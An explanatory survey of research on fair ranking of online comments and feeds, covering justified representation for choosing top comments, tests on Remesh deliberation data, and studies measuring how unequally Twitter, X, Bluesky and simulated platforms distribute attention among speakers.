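Ranking by diverse approval moves a comment down when only one side likes it. But a comment section has room for several top comments, so no single comment has to please everyone. Revel and colleagues at Meta and Harvard let the platform keep whatever score it uses, but require the top comments to include at least one comment that each large group of like-minded readers approves of. They connect this requirement to the deliberative theorists Fishkin and Luskin, who say a discussion should give attention to every viewpoint held by a significant part of the population.

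The condition comes from the theory of committee elections. Suppose 60 of 100 voters approve the same five candidates, and the other 40 all approve a sixth. If the five most popular candidates win, 40 voters have no representative. In 2017, Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed justified representation, a minimum standard that rules out such results. Revel and colleagues apply it by treating comments as candidates and readers as voters.

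### Cohesive groups

Let *n* be the number of users and *k* the number of top places. Each user *u* has an approval set $A_u$, which contains the comments that user approves. A group *G* is cohesive if at least one comment appears in every member's approval set:

$$\bigcap_{u \in G} A_u \neq \emptyset$$

If *n* users shared *k* places equally, every *n*/*k* users would be entitled to one place. A set of *k* comments satisfies justified representation if every cohesive group of at least *n*/*k* users has a member who approves at least one comment in the set.

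For example, if 400 people vote on the comments under an article about rents, and there are eight top places, a group needs 50 members to qualify. If 60 people approve a tenant's comment about damp, the platform must show a comment that at least one of them approves, though it need not be the tenant's. The same rule applies to any 50 of the 60, so at most 49 of them can end up with nothing they approve in the top eight.

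Diverse approval depends on whether the platform divides readers by party, housing or something else. Justified representation doesn't require the platform to choose a division, because it groups readers by the comments they approve. Tenants from both parties who approve the same comment can count as a group under an article about rents, and the group may be different under an article about basketball. Revel and colleagues add that platforms often can't use demographic labels for legal and privacy reasons. The rule still doesn't protect a group smaller than *n*/*k*, however strongly its members agree.

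### Six readers and three places

Revel and colleagues illustrate the problem using a platform that has six users, three red and three blue, and picks three comments by diverse approval. The approvals below fit their description, with readers A, B and C red and D, E and F blue.

| Comment | Readers who approve | Red approval | Blue approval | Diverse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | 33% | 33% | 33% |
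| 2 | A, D | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | A, D | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | B, C | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | E, F | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The platform picks the first three comments. A and D approve of all three, and the other four readers approve of none. Approval from both sides can thus come from the same few people on each side.

With six readers and three places, a group needs at least two readers to qualify, so B and C are a large enough group, and so are E and F. Justified representation therefore requires comments 4 and 5, which leaves one place for a comment that A and D like. All six readers then approve at least one of the three comments.

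### The price of the guarantee

The guarantee may force a platform to accept comments that score less well. Revel and colleagues define its price as a ratio:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{highest total score of any } k \text{ comments}}{\text{highest total score of any } k \text{ comments that satisfy the rule}}$$

A price of 1 means the guarantee does not lower the total score. In the example, the three bridging comments have a total diverse approval of 1, and the best set that satisfies the rule has a total of one third, so the price is 3. If the platform ranked by number of approvals instead, the price would be 1, because each comment has two approvals.

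When a text classifier scores the comments, for example on civility, the rule can lower the total score of the top comments by an arbitrarily large factor. Imagine eight groups of equal size, each approving only one comment, and a classifier that scores all eight comments close to zero. The rule fills every top place with those comments, and the closer their scores are to zero, the larger the factor. This can happen because the classifier's scores don't depend on what readers approve.

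Following the rule reduces the highest possible total score by at most a factor of *k*, for any score that is positive only when somebody approves the comment. Revel and colleagues prove that any comment with at least one approval belongs to some set that satisfies the rule. The platform can therefore always keep its highest-scoring comment, and no set of *k* comments can score more than *k* times as much as that one. Diverse approval can reach this limit, as in the six-reader example. For engagement, counted as the number of approvals, Elkind and colleagues had already shown that the worst-case factor grows only as the square root of *k*.

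These worst cases need unusual patterns of opinion. If all users fall into γ cohesive groups, with γ smaller than *k*, the price is at most

$$\frac{k}{k-\gamma}$$

whatever the score. The platform can take one comment that each group unanimously approves, which uses at most γ places and gives every user something. It can then fill the other *k* − γ places with its highest-scoring comments. With eight places and three groups, the price is at most 8/(8 − 3) = 1.6, so the platform keeps at least 62.5% of the best possible score. With 20 places it would be at most 1.18.

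Because real groups rarely agree unanimously, Revel and colleagues also prove a bound for groups whose members' preferences scatter around a shared ranking. The bound holds with high probability and approaches *k*/(*k* − γ) as the scatter shrinks.

### A greedy algorithm

Finding the best set that satisfies the rule is too slow for a large platform because no known method solves all such problems quickly. Revel and colleagues instead use a two-stage shortcut called GreedyCC.

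In the first stage, the algorithm considers only unrepresented users, meaning those who don't approve any comment already in the set. It repeatedly adds the comment that the most unrepresented users approve, as long as there are at least *n*/*k* of them. When no remaining comment has that many, the set satisfies the rule. This stage can't run out of places, because each comment it adds represents at least *n*/*k* more users. The second stage fills any remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

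The first stage does not use the score, so the algorithm may choose a low-scoring comment even when a higher-scoring one would also satisfy the rule.

### Comments on campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the method on data from Remesh, a company whose software lets large groups answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. The data came from two sessions in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans, on campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions, the researchers picked eight comments, once with the guarantee and once without it. They used three scores: the number of approvals, diverse approval across left, centre and right, and the average of Perspective's seven bridging attributes. They counted anyone who approved none of the eight comments as unrepresented.

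| Score | Unrepresented without the guarantee | Unrepresented with it | Questions where the top eight already satisfied the rule | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 4% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.18 |

Two of the Perspective figures differ slightly from the averages of the paper's per-question results, which are 5% unrepresented without the guarantee and a price of 1.12. Either way, the guarantee left far fewer people unrepresented under the first two scores and lowered those scores only slightly. The unrepresented share fell in 25 of the 30 combinations of question and score, stayed the same in four, and rose from 0% to 1% in one.

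The guarantee lowered the selected comments' scores only slightly because the first stage never needed more than two comments, which left at least six of the eight places to be filled by score. People seem to have split into a few large camps over the protests. The guarantee could lower scores much more on a subject that divides people into seven or eight smaller camps.

The measured prices also reflect how GreedyCC selects comments rather than the representation requirement itself. The eight comments Perspective scored highest already satisfied justified representation on every question, so the requirement's true price was exactly 1, meaning no loss of score. GreedyCC lowered the score anyway because its first stage ignores it. A platform could avoid this loss by checking its usual top comments first and changing them only if they don't satisfy justified representation.

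But that would also give up some of the benefit. On a question about how administrators had handled the protests, the top eight comments by diverse approval satisfied the rule even though 23% of participants, about 70 people, approved none of them. The rule protects only groups of at least 39 people who all approve the same comment, and there was no such group among those 70. GreedyCC cut the share of participants who approved none of the top comments to 2%. Much of the improvement in such cases comes from the algorithm's search for widely approved comments, which goes beyond what the rule requires.

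The guarantee doesn't ensure that the added comments contain arguments. For a question about limiting inappropriate protests, GreedyCC added a comment that read, in full, "Crowd control; dialogue." Many people could agree with it, but it contained no argument for opponents to consider.

### Votes that nobody cast

Most of the approvals in this test are predictions, because Remesh participants vote on only a few of the other comments. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Remesh selects these votes at random and trains a model on them to predict the rest. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the reported accuracy as 75 to 80%. Revel and colleagues converted the predicted probabilities into approvals with a 50% cut-off, so a person with a 51% chance of agreeing counted the same as one with a 99% chance.

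Errors at this rate can badly distort a count of unrepresented people. If someone approves none of eight comments, and the model has an independent 20% chance of getting each vote wrong, it gets all eight right only 17% of the time ($0.8^8$) and counts the person as represented the other 83%. Real errors aren't independent, and the model may be better at recognising disapproval, so the distortion is probably smaller. GreedyCC adds bias because it picks the comments with the most predicted supporters, which tend to be comments whose support the model overestimates. Part of the fall from 18% to 5% could therefore come from prediction errors.

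Perspective's good result may have a similar cause. Revel and colleagues suggest that comments chosen for qualities such as respect and reasoning may appeal to more kinds of people than comments chosen for diverse approval across three political groups. They note that the Remesh model may also predict more agreement with longer comments, which Perspective scores higher too.

Researchers can't yet say how large the errors from predicted votes are. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists a margin of error for results that include predicted votes as something still to develop. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a model could get 80% of votes right and make most of its mistakes about one minority, the kind of group the guarantee is meant to protect. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) compared prediction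 models on four consultations with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes, and found that models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved patterns such as consensus, conflict and minority support.

Platforms could also collect more useful votes by choosing which comments to show each reader. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, prove that methods which don't adapt their questions to earlier answers need an impractical amount of information. Their adaptive method shows each new participant the comments that look promising from previous votes, and it satisfies common standards of representation even when people vote on a small fraction of comments. A news site that did this would show some readers less polished or less popular comments. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*,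 still lists choosing a representative set from partly known approvals as a problem that needs further research.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from prediction. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared similar algorithms on British data in which people had voted on every opinion in their group. Selection based on justified representation left fewer people unrepresented than engagement ranking did, except when the algorithms picked only one opinion. But each group had only five people and five opinions, which is a poor model of a busy comment section.

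### Whose approval counts

Revel and colleagues leave each platform to decide who counts among the *n* users. Suppose 10,000 people read an article, 400 of them vote on comments, and there are eight top places. If every reader counts, a group needs 1,250 members to be guaranteed a place. With only 400 voters, no comment can get that many approvals, so any eight comments satisfy the rule. If only voters count, a group needs 50 members, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 9,600 people who read without voting.

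Most platforms would also have to use likes instead of votes. People like a comment because it is funny or because a friend wrote it, and they may avoid publicly liking an unpopular view they hold. A cohesive group might then consist of people who enjoyed the same joke, and those who share the unpopular view would not appear in the data as a group.

Organised voters could exploit the guarantee. If ten of 80 voters, an eighth of the total, approve the same comment and no others, the rule gives that comment a top place. Under diverse approval, they would also need support from the other groups. The Remesh data can't show how common such campaigns would be, since the participants were a recruited sample with no reason to coordinate. The rule also ignores accuracy. If a group of the same size approves only a false claim about vaccines, the rule gives that claim a top place unless moderators have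 already removed it.

The guarantee makes most sense where everyone sees the same list. If an eighth of readers want a rent cap, a shared list that includes their view also shows it to landlords, which serves Cohen and Fung's diversity condition. In a personalised feed, a platform could meet the guarantee by showing people only their own side's posts, so opponents would never see each other's arguments.

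Revel and colleagues reordered existing comments but did not show the new lists to readers. They recommend live experiments, since readers might react differently to a comment in a prominent place, and writers might change what they post. The test therefore shows that a platform could apply the constraint without lowering its score much, but it doesn't show that the discussion would improve.

### Stronger guarantees

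Justified representation doesn't guarantee large groups more places than small ones. Hafid and colleagues illustrate this with three people and three places. Two people approve comments α and α′, and the third approves β and β′. A platform can satisfy the rule by picking α, β and β′, but two thirds of the people then get one third of the places. They also note that one or two comments were enough to satisfy the rule in the Remesh test, so the guarantee didn't cover about 75% of the top places.

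Extended justified representation, from the same 2017 paper by Aziz and colleagues, entitles larger groups to more comments. For any whole number ℓ, a group of at least ℓ × *n*/*k* users who agree on at least ℓ comments must include someone who approves at least ℓ of the selected ones. The two people who share α and α′ are therefore entitled to both. A later version by Brill and Peters, EJR+, also protects large groups that agree on only one comment, if the platform has left that comment out. Revel and colleagues found that all but one of their constrained sets satisfied EJR+, although they had not enforced it.

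These versions still guarantee the result to only one member of each group, though they also apply to every large enough subgroup. Balanced justified representation, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2024, comes closer to covering everyone. The platform must be able to assign each user to one selected comment, with nearly equal numbers assigned to each. Under this assignment, in any group of *n*/*k* users who all approve the same comment, at least one must be assigned to a comment they approve. One very popular comment therefore can't represent half the readers while the remaining places are filled without regard to whom they represent.

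Hafid and colleagues tested this rule on six of the Remesh questions, along with their own variant, which also avoids picking comments that have nearly the same supporters. On the two most divisive questions, the variant usually left the fewest people unrepresented when there were two or three places. With more places, a method that spread its choices across the range of opinion sometimes did better than justified representation or the balanced rule. Engagement ranking did no better than picking comments at random. These results rely on the same predicted votes as the original test. The team also uses a greedy approximation and doesn't prove that a set of comments meeting its full definition always exists.

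None of these rules determines the order of the selected comments. A platform could satisfy any of them and still put the same group's comment in eighth place every day, where fewer people would read it. Other researchers have developed versions of the rules for whole rankings, but Revel and colleagues say it isn't clear how to combine those versions with a score.

### Auditing questions for experts

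People can also use justified representation to check a set that someone else has chosen. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 expert panels at deliberative polls, where a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then questions experts. Participants propose far more questions than the experts have time to answer, so a moderator picks between 5 and 15.

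For each list, the team found the largest group of participants who would all have been better served by the same unasked question, and divided its size by *n*/*k*. A list fails if the result is 1 or more. The moderators' lists failed for half the panels. The worst result was 2.23, meaning about 60 of the 293 participants would have been better served by one question the moderator left out. Lists that GPT-4o wrote from the participants' proposals passed on average for nine of the 12 panels. An optimisation program found a passing list among the participants' own questions every time, as the theory guarantees.

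The team had no votes, so they inferred how much each participant would value a question from how closely its text resembled the question that participant had proposed, as measured by a language model. Someone who cared about two topics but asked about one would count only towards that one. The results were similar with three different models, but nobody asked the participants whether the inferences were right. De and colleagues have built the audit into an online platform that organisers have used for hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries. They suggest checking the inferences with participants during a live event.

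## Measuring who gets attention on Twitter and X

Justified representation protects readers, so a platform could satisfy it every day with comments by the same few writers. Cohen and Fung's expression condition concerns speakers' chances of reaching an audience. Those chances are hard to observe, so researchers have mostly measured how unequally a platform divides followers, views and shares among the people who post. Much of this work concerns Twitter, which for years let outsiders collect its data.

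### The Gini coefficient

Most of these studies use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to income and wealth. It compares every speaker with every other. If *n* people post, speaker *i* gets $x_i$ views, and the mean is $\bar{x}$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose four people post about a rent cap and get 0, 0, 10 and 30 views, for a mean of 10. The differences within the six pairs add up to 100, and the formula counts each pair twice, so *G* is 200/320, or about 0.63. Equal views would give 0. If one person got every view, *G* would be 0.75, the maximum for four speakers. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of speakers grows.

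### Twitter before and after ranking

Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, tracked 5,600 randomly chosen Twitter users from March to October 2014. The table shows how three kinds of attention were divided among these users.

| | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | about 60% | over 96% | 0.94 |
| Retweets | about 50% | 93% | 0.90 |
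| Mentions | about 66% | 93% | 0.91 |

The coefficient for the number of tweets people posted was only 0.59, so attention was much more unequal than posting. Zhu and Lerman put the coefficient for American incomes below 0.5 and for wealth at around 0.8. They write that the top 1% got far more attention than everyone else combined, which is true of followers and mentions, but the two groups got about equal shares of retweets.

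Twitter didn't begin ranking its feed until 2016, so this inequality arose while people saw the newest posts first. Zhu and Lerman trace it to a feedback loop. A retweet or mention shows a user's name to new people, some of whom follow that user, and a larger following brings more retweets. Users with few followers were also more likely to lose them. Just switching off a platform's ranking is therefore unlikely to give users equal audiences.

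Zhu and Lerman also see a possible benefit in concentrated attention, because people who have all read the same story have something to talk about. Low fragmentation, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues want from a deliberative news recommender, serves the same purpose.

Twitter's own staff could count views as well as followers. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 100 million people who tweeted in August 2021. Twitter recorded an impression when at least half of a tweet stayed visible for at least half a second. For impressions and every type of reaction the team counted, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors got more than 70% of the total. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Lazovich (2022) puts the top 1%'s share at almost 80%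 of impressions and almost 90% of quote tweets. These figures don't prove that inequality grew after 2014, because the earlier random sample of 5,600 people would usually miss the few largest accounts.

The team's main aim was to find out which measures of inequality would be useful to engineers. They compared seven, including the five below.

| Measure | What it reports | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
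| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two authors, relative to the mean | Stable from sample to sample | Hard to explain, and can't focus on the top or the bottom |
| Atkinson index | Inequality, with an adjustable weight on the authors who get least | Can focus on the bottom | Hard to explain |
| Share of the top 1% | Percentage of the total that goes to the top 1% of authors | Easy to explain, and differs clearly between distributions | Can't be worked out from the same figure for subgroups |
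| 80/20 share ratio | The top fifth's total divided by the bottom fifth's | Fairly easy to explain | Undefined when the bottom fifth gets nothing |
| Percentage of equal share | How large a bottom group has to be to match the total of everyone above it | Easy to explain | Hardly differs between very unequal distributions |

The share of the top 1% was the best measure overall. The 80/20 ratio worked only for impressions, because the bottom fifth of authors got no likes, replies or retweets.

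The measures also helped locate the source of the inequality. The top 1% of authors got about 77% of impressions from accounts that readers followed, and close to 99% of impressions from some kinds of suggested posts by accounts that readers didn't follow. Lazovich and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the network. When an author gains a follower, one more person can see the author's posts through following them. But Twitter also suggested posts that a reader's contacts had liked, so if the new follower likes a post, Twitter can suggest it to all of that follower's own followers. Impressions from such suggestions can therefore grow faster than an author's following.

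### What the coefficient leaves out

The coefficient doesn't depend on who gets the most views. If a landlord gets 90 views and a tenant gets 10, *G* is 0.4, and it stays 0.4 if they swap places. A platform could replace every tenant among its most-viewed speakers with a landlord without changing *G*.

It does depend on whom one counts. If 100 speakers get equal views, *G* is 0. If the platform also has 900 accounts that never post, and the researcher includes them, *G* is 0.9, although nothing has changed for anyone who speaks. More generally, if a share *s* of accounts get any views and the coefficient among them is *G*, adding all the accounts with no views raises it to

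$$G' = 1 - s(1 - G)$$

Published Gini coefficients are hard to compare because they depend on whether accounts with no exposure are counted. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts on X during the American election campaign and collected almost ten million posts from their For You feeds. The average Gini coefficient was just over 0.45, less than half of Twitter's figure for 2021. But Ye and colleagues counted only accounts that appeared in a test account's feed. If only one in ten of the accounts that posted had appeared, counting the rest as zeros would raise the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.945. Zeros also affect Lazovich and colleagues' comparison of sources. They counted an author as zero for any kind of suggestion that never featured that author, so a kind that Twitter used rarely would look unequal for that reason alone.

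Third, the coefficient does not measure who hears whom. If 50 landlords and 50 tenants formed two separate, sealed communities, and every speaker got 1,000 views from members of their own community, the coefficient would be 0, but no landlord would ever read a tenant's post. The condition for diversity would fail completely, and neither side could answer the other's arguments.

The top 1%'s share of attention has the same problems. It does not change when people swap places or live in sealed communities, and adding the 900 silent accounts raises it from 1% to 10%.

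### Impressions and attention

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar defines attention as turning one's mind towards content and processing it, whether fleetingly or deeply. An impression only means that a post was on the screen. In half a second, a reader can recognise a face but can hardly follow an argument about housing policy.

Viewing time is a closer measure of attention than impressions, and it can show a different level of inequality. If two speakers get 1,000 impressions each, *G* for impressions is 0. But if people spend ten seconds per impression on one speaker's posts and half a second on the other's, the speakers get 10,000 and 500 seconds of viewing time, and *G* for viewing time is 0.45. Viewing time still doesn't distinguish reading a post from looking away while it is on screen.

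Outside researchers usually don't have data on how long people view each post, so they have to make assumptions. Ye and colleagues gave more weight to posts near the top of a feed, assuming that the top 20% of a feed gets 70% of a reader's attention. They took this proportion from research on TikTok and YouTube, which found that the most popular fifth of an account's videos get over 70% of its views. That research measured how popular videos became and didn't measure how far down a feed people read. The weights may still be roughly right, but the coefficient depends on a guess about readers as well as on what X displayed.

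### Amplified compared with what

A measure of amplification avoids one weakness of the Gini coefficient because it names who gained. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, had an unusually good comparison. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old newest-first feed, and by 2020 this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. For any set of posts *T*, the team defined amplification as

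$$a(T) = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw a post in } T}{\text{share of newest-first users who did}} - 1$$

A value of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means double. The team applied this measure to posts by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Every major party reached more people in ranked feeds, but in every country except Germany the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. In Canada the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

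Yet individual politicians' gains had no significant relation to their party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In one party, the politicians start with the same 100 readers and end up with separate audiences, so the party's reach grows from 100 to 400. In the other, they start with separate readers and end up sharing the same 200, so the party's reach stays at 200.

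Even in this comparison, ranking affected both groups, because people in the newest-first group followed people who had ranked feeds and saw what they shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking they measured was partly a product of the experiment.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared each participant's ranked feed with their newest-first feed, using data that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Their measure of centralisation rises towards 1 as the gap widens between the most widely shown account and the rest. It was 0.24 for the newest-first feeds and 0.46 for the ranked ones. Much of the difference came from Elon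 Musk, whose posts appeared in 94 of the 376 newest-first feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, cites reporting that Musk had engineers change the ranking in 2023 to promote his own posts to all users.

Six of the ten most widely shown accounts in the newest-first feeds belonged to news organisations, including *The New York Times* and Fox News, but none of the six made the top ten in the ranked feeds, where political commentators took several of the places. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, but this advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and what kind of verification the account had. The data can't prove that these factors caused the gains, but they make it less likely that the gains came from a simple preference for right-wing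 accounts.

A later study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. In 2023, participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both their ranked and newest-first feeds. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the newest-first feeds and 11% of those in the ranked feeds. The typical post in a ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in a newest-first feed. Some of that gap is probably due to age, because newer posts have had less time to collect likes. Some of the likes must also have come from earlier ranking, which had already shown those posts to other users.

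All these studies treat the newest-first feed as neutral, although it favours frequent posters. It also contains only accounts the reader already follows, so it can't serve as a baseline for posts from anyone else. Ye and colleagues therefore compared their partisan test accounts with accounts that followed a politically balanced set of politicians and news outlets. In that comparison, Musk was one of the three accounts that X held back most in the feeds of left-leaning test accounts. A year and a half earlier, Efstratiou and colleagues had found that Musk gained the most reach. X may have changed in between, but the results don't conflict, because a speaker can reach far more people than in a newest-first feed while reaching fewer left-leaning readers than balanced ones.

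Lazar suggests a scale that needs no comparison feed. A post scores 0 if the platform leaves it off every user's shortlist of candidates and 1 if the platform puts it at the top of every list. The scale measures how much distribution a post gets, but judging whether 0.3 is too much requires a separate standard.

The usual baseline, a newest-first feed, is also becoming harder to observe. According to Social Media Today, X now uses its AI model Grok to rank even the Following feed by default. Users and researchers can still switch to newest first, but fewer users will ordinarily see their feed that way.

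### Reach and fair opportunity

Suppose a landlord's posts reach 2,000 people and a tenant's reach 200. Whether this is unfair to the tenant depends on how many people the tenant's posts would have reached on a fair platform. That number might also be 200, perhaps because few people care about the subject, but if it is 1,500, the platform has denied the tenant most of that audience. The logs record only actual reach, so to judge opportunity, researchers need to estimate the reach posts would have had under fair conditions, which requires an account of fairness.

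Brown, like Lazar, bases this account on Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, and counts advantages from money, spare time or familiarity with the technology as unfair. To apply either account, someone still has to distinguish talent from skill at getting the algorithm to promote one's posts.

One way to avoid this difficulty is to compare posts with the same text. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, did this on Bluesky, a network where anyone can publish a feed with its own ranking rule. Between February and April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes. In 250 feeds, they found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text by different authors, published within two hours of each other. In a third of the sets, one copy reached the top 50 and another did not.

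Whether the feed had shown an author's posts before explained part of the gap. When an author the feed had never shown was compared with one it had, the new author ranked higher only 16% of the time. New authors who had more followers than their competitor still ranked lower in 74% of comparisons. Differences in images, hashtags and post type had no detectable effect.

This is the best available evidence that equally good posts can have unequal chances, since no difference in the writing can explain the result. It doesn't quite establish unfairness, because most of the duplicates were headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, and most of the feeds don't reveal how they work. A feed's creator might, for instance, have admitted only trusted accounts for good reasons. The results also show that letting users choose among thousands of feeds doesn't automatically give newcomers a fair start.

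Language models allow a more controlled test, which has become more relevant as platforms use them for ranking. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their age, race, income and other characteristics in a survey. Three language models repeatedly chose ten posts out of 100. Even when the models saw only the text, the authors they chose averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When the models also saw each post's likes and retweets, the chosen authors' average rose to about 116,000. A few very large accounts can greatly raise such averages, but the direction of the difference fits the feedback loop Zhu and Lerman described.

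The models also favoured some groups without data on who belonged to them. People aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points, while all three models under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Part of the reason is that all three models favoured posts about news and social problems, which made up 49% of the posts by people over 65 but only 15% of those by people under 25. After Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical gap between groups shrank by about a third.

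Whether to make that adjustment is a question about fairness. A platform that wants public debate might defend a preference for news, and the age gap would then partly reflect a legitimate standard. But young people may discuss rents through jokes and personal stories that the models don't classify as political, and the adjustment would then hide their disadvantage. The data alone can't determine which description is right.

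Platforms often lack the personal data for comparisons like these. In such cases, *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) recommends using overall inequality as a rough substitute. The recommendation covers only average gaps between groups, and a small group can do very badly while the average improves. Lazovich and colleagues likewise say that inequality measures can't replace a check on how the system treats under-represented groups.

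### What people see elsewhere

People also get political information from television, other apps and their friends, so measuring inequality on one platform can overstate how unequally speakers are heard overall. Suppose a landlord gets 900 views on X and 100 on TikTok, and a tenant gets 100 on X and 900 on TikTok. Each platform has a Gini coefficient of 0.4, but each speaker gets 1,000 views in total. Adding platforms together can also widen the gap if the same people lead on all of them.

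Few studies cover several platforms. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) uses the earnings of 104,719 creators on Patreon, a site where fans pay for extra content. Patreon does little to help creators find an audience, so their earnings partly reflect the attention they get elsewhere. Among creators who relied on YouTube, Twitch, Instagram or Facebook, earnings became more concentrated between 2018 and 2024, with most of the loss falling on middle earners. The study treats ranking as only one possible cause. Earnings are also a weak measure of political attention, since a tenants' group can change a city's housing policy without selling anything.

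The study compares platforms but doesn't follow individual citizens across them. To find out whether someone heard both sides of the rent debate, researchers would have to record what that person saw on every screen and heard on the radio. Few people would agree to that, and those who did might not be typical.

### A simulated platform

Outsiders can't change how a whole platform works, so for *Can We Fix Social Media?* Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small simulated one. The language model GPT-4o-mini plays its 500 users, each with a personality based on a respondent to a national American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user may write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each user's timeline contains ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five popular ones from other accounts.

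Attention soon became concentrated. On average over five runs, the Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. The users mostly followed members of their own party, and more partisan users had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six reforms.

| Reform | Inequality of attention | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
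|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 for followers, 0.94 for reposts | 203 | – |
| Newest posts from strangers instead of popular ones | 0.51 and 0.73 | 56 | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Fewer reposts count in a post's favour | Lower | 132 | None measurable on partisanship |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | 188 | Little change |
| Posts that Perspective scores highly for empathy and reasoning | Slightly higher | 168 | Partisan users lost influence, and slightly more people followed the other side |
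| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | Slightly higher | 192 | Little change |

The reform based on Perspective is the most relevant to deliberative ranking. It was the only one that clearly reduced the advantage of partisan users, but it also directed attention to the few posts that scored well. A platform that ranked by the quality of argument might likewise make speakers' chances of being heard less equal. Whether this reform increased inequality also depends on the measure, because the most-followed user lost followers while the Gini coefficient rose.

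Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms and may be built into networks that grow through reposting. Their simulation only partly supports this. In the unreformed version, half of every timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Removing this ranking reduced inequality far more than any other change tested, but inequality remained considerable and users still followed their own side.

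The simulation's numbers aren't very reliable. In 2014, when Twitter showed the newest posts first, its Gini coefficient for followers was 0.94, compared with 0.51 in the simulation's newest-first version. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the simulated users all saw posts by strangers and had little time to build a following. But the difference is large enough to rule out using the simulation to predict what would happen on X. Larooij and Törnberg describe the effects as upper limits because they applied each reform in an extreme form, but this is true only if the simulated users behave like real ones.

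Researchers doubt that simulated users behave like real ones. In a 2025 review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg found that many teams check only whether the simulated posts look plausible. At worst, a team asks a language model to rate its own believability. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls this a "validation crisis". In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), Münker, Schwager and Rettinger tested how well models imitate real users of X in English and German. They argue that teams should check a simulation against real behaviour in the setting they want to study. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns when they ran their own simulation, without reforms, on two other language models. The patterns are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but the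 check doesn't compare the simulated users with real people. The two researchers present their findings as a starting point for further research. The most useful is the possible conflict between better arguments and equal attention, which a platform could test in a live experiment.

### Who is able to measure

The best figures in this field came from Twitter's own staff, because only the company could count impressions for 100 million authors or keep a random group on an unranked feed for years. Larooij and Törnberg note that the major platforms have since restricted the data they give to researchers, so most recent studies rely on partial data.

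Every method of studying a platform from outside has limits. Browser extensions record what real people see, but they depend on volunteers, as in the re-ranking experiments. Test accounts are easy to control, but those that Ye and colleagues used never clicked on anything, so X couldn't learn from their behaviour as it would from a person's. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded the public counters of 2,753 political videos every hour for most of April 2026. These counters show the number of plays, but not who watched or how often TikTok offered the video to people who skipped it. Bluesky is open enough for Wang and Singhal's method, but it is much smaller than X. None of these methods can produce a Gini coefficient for all the speakers on a large commercial platform.

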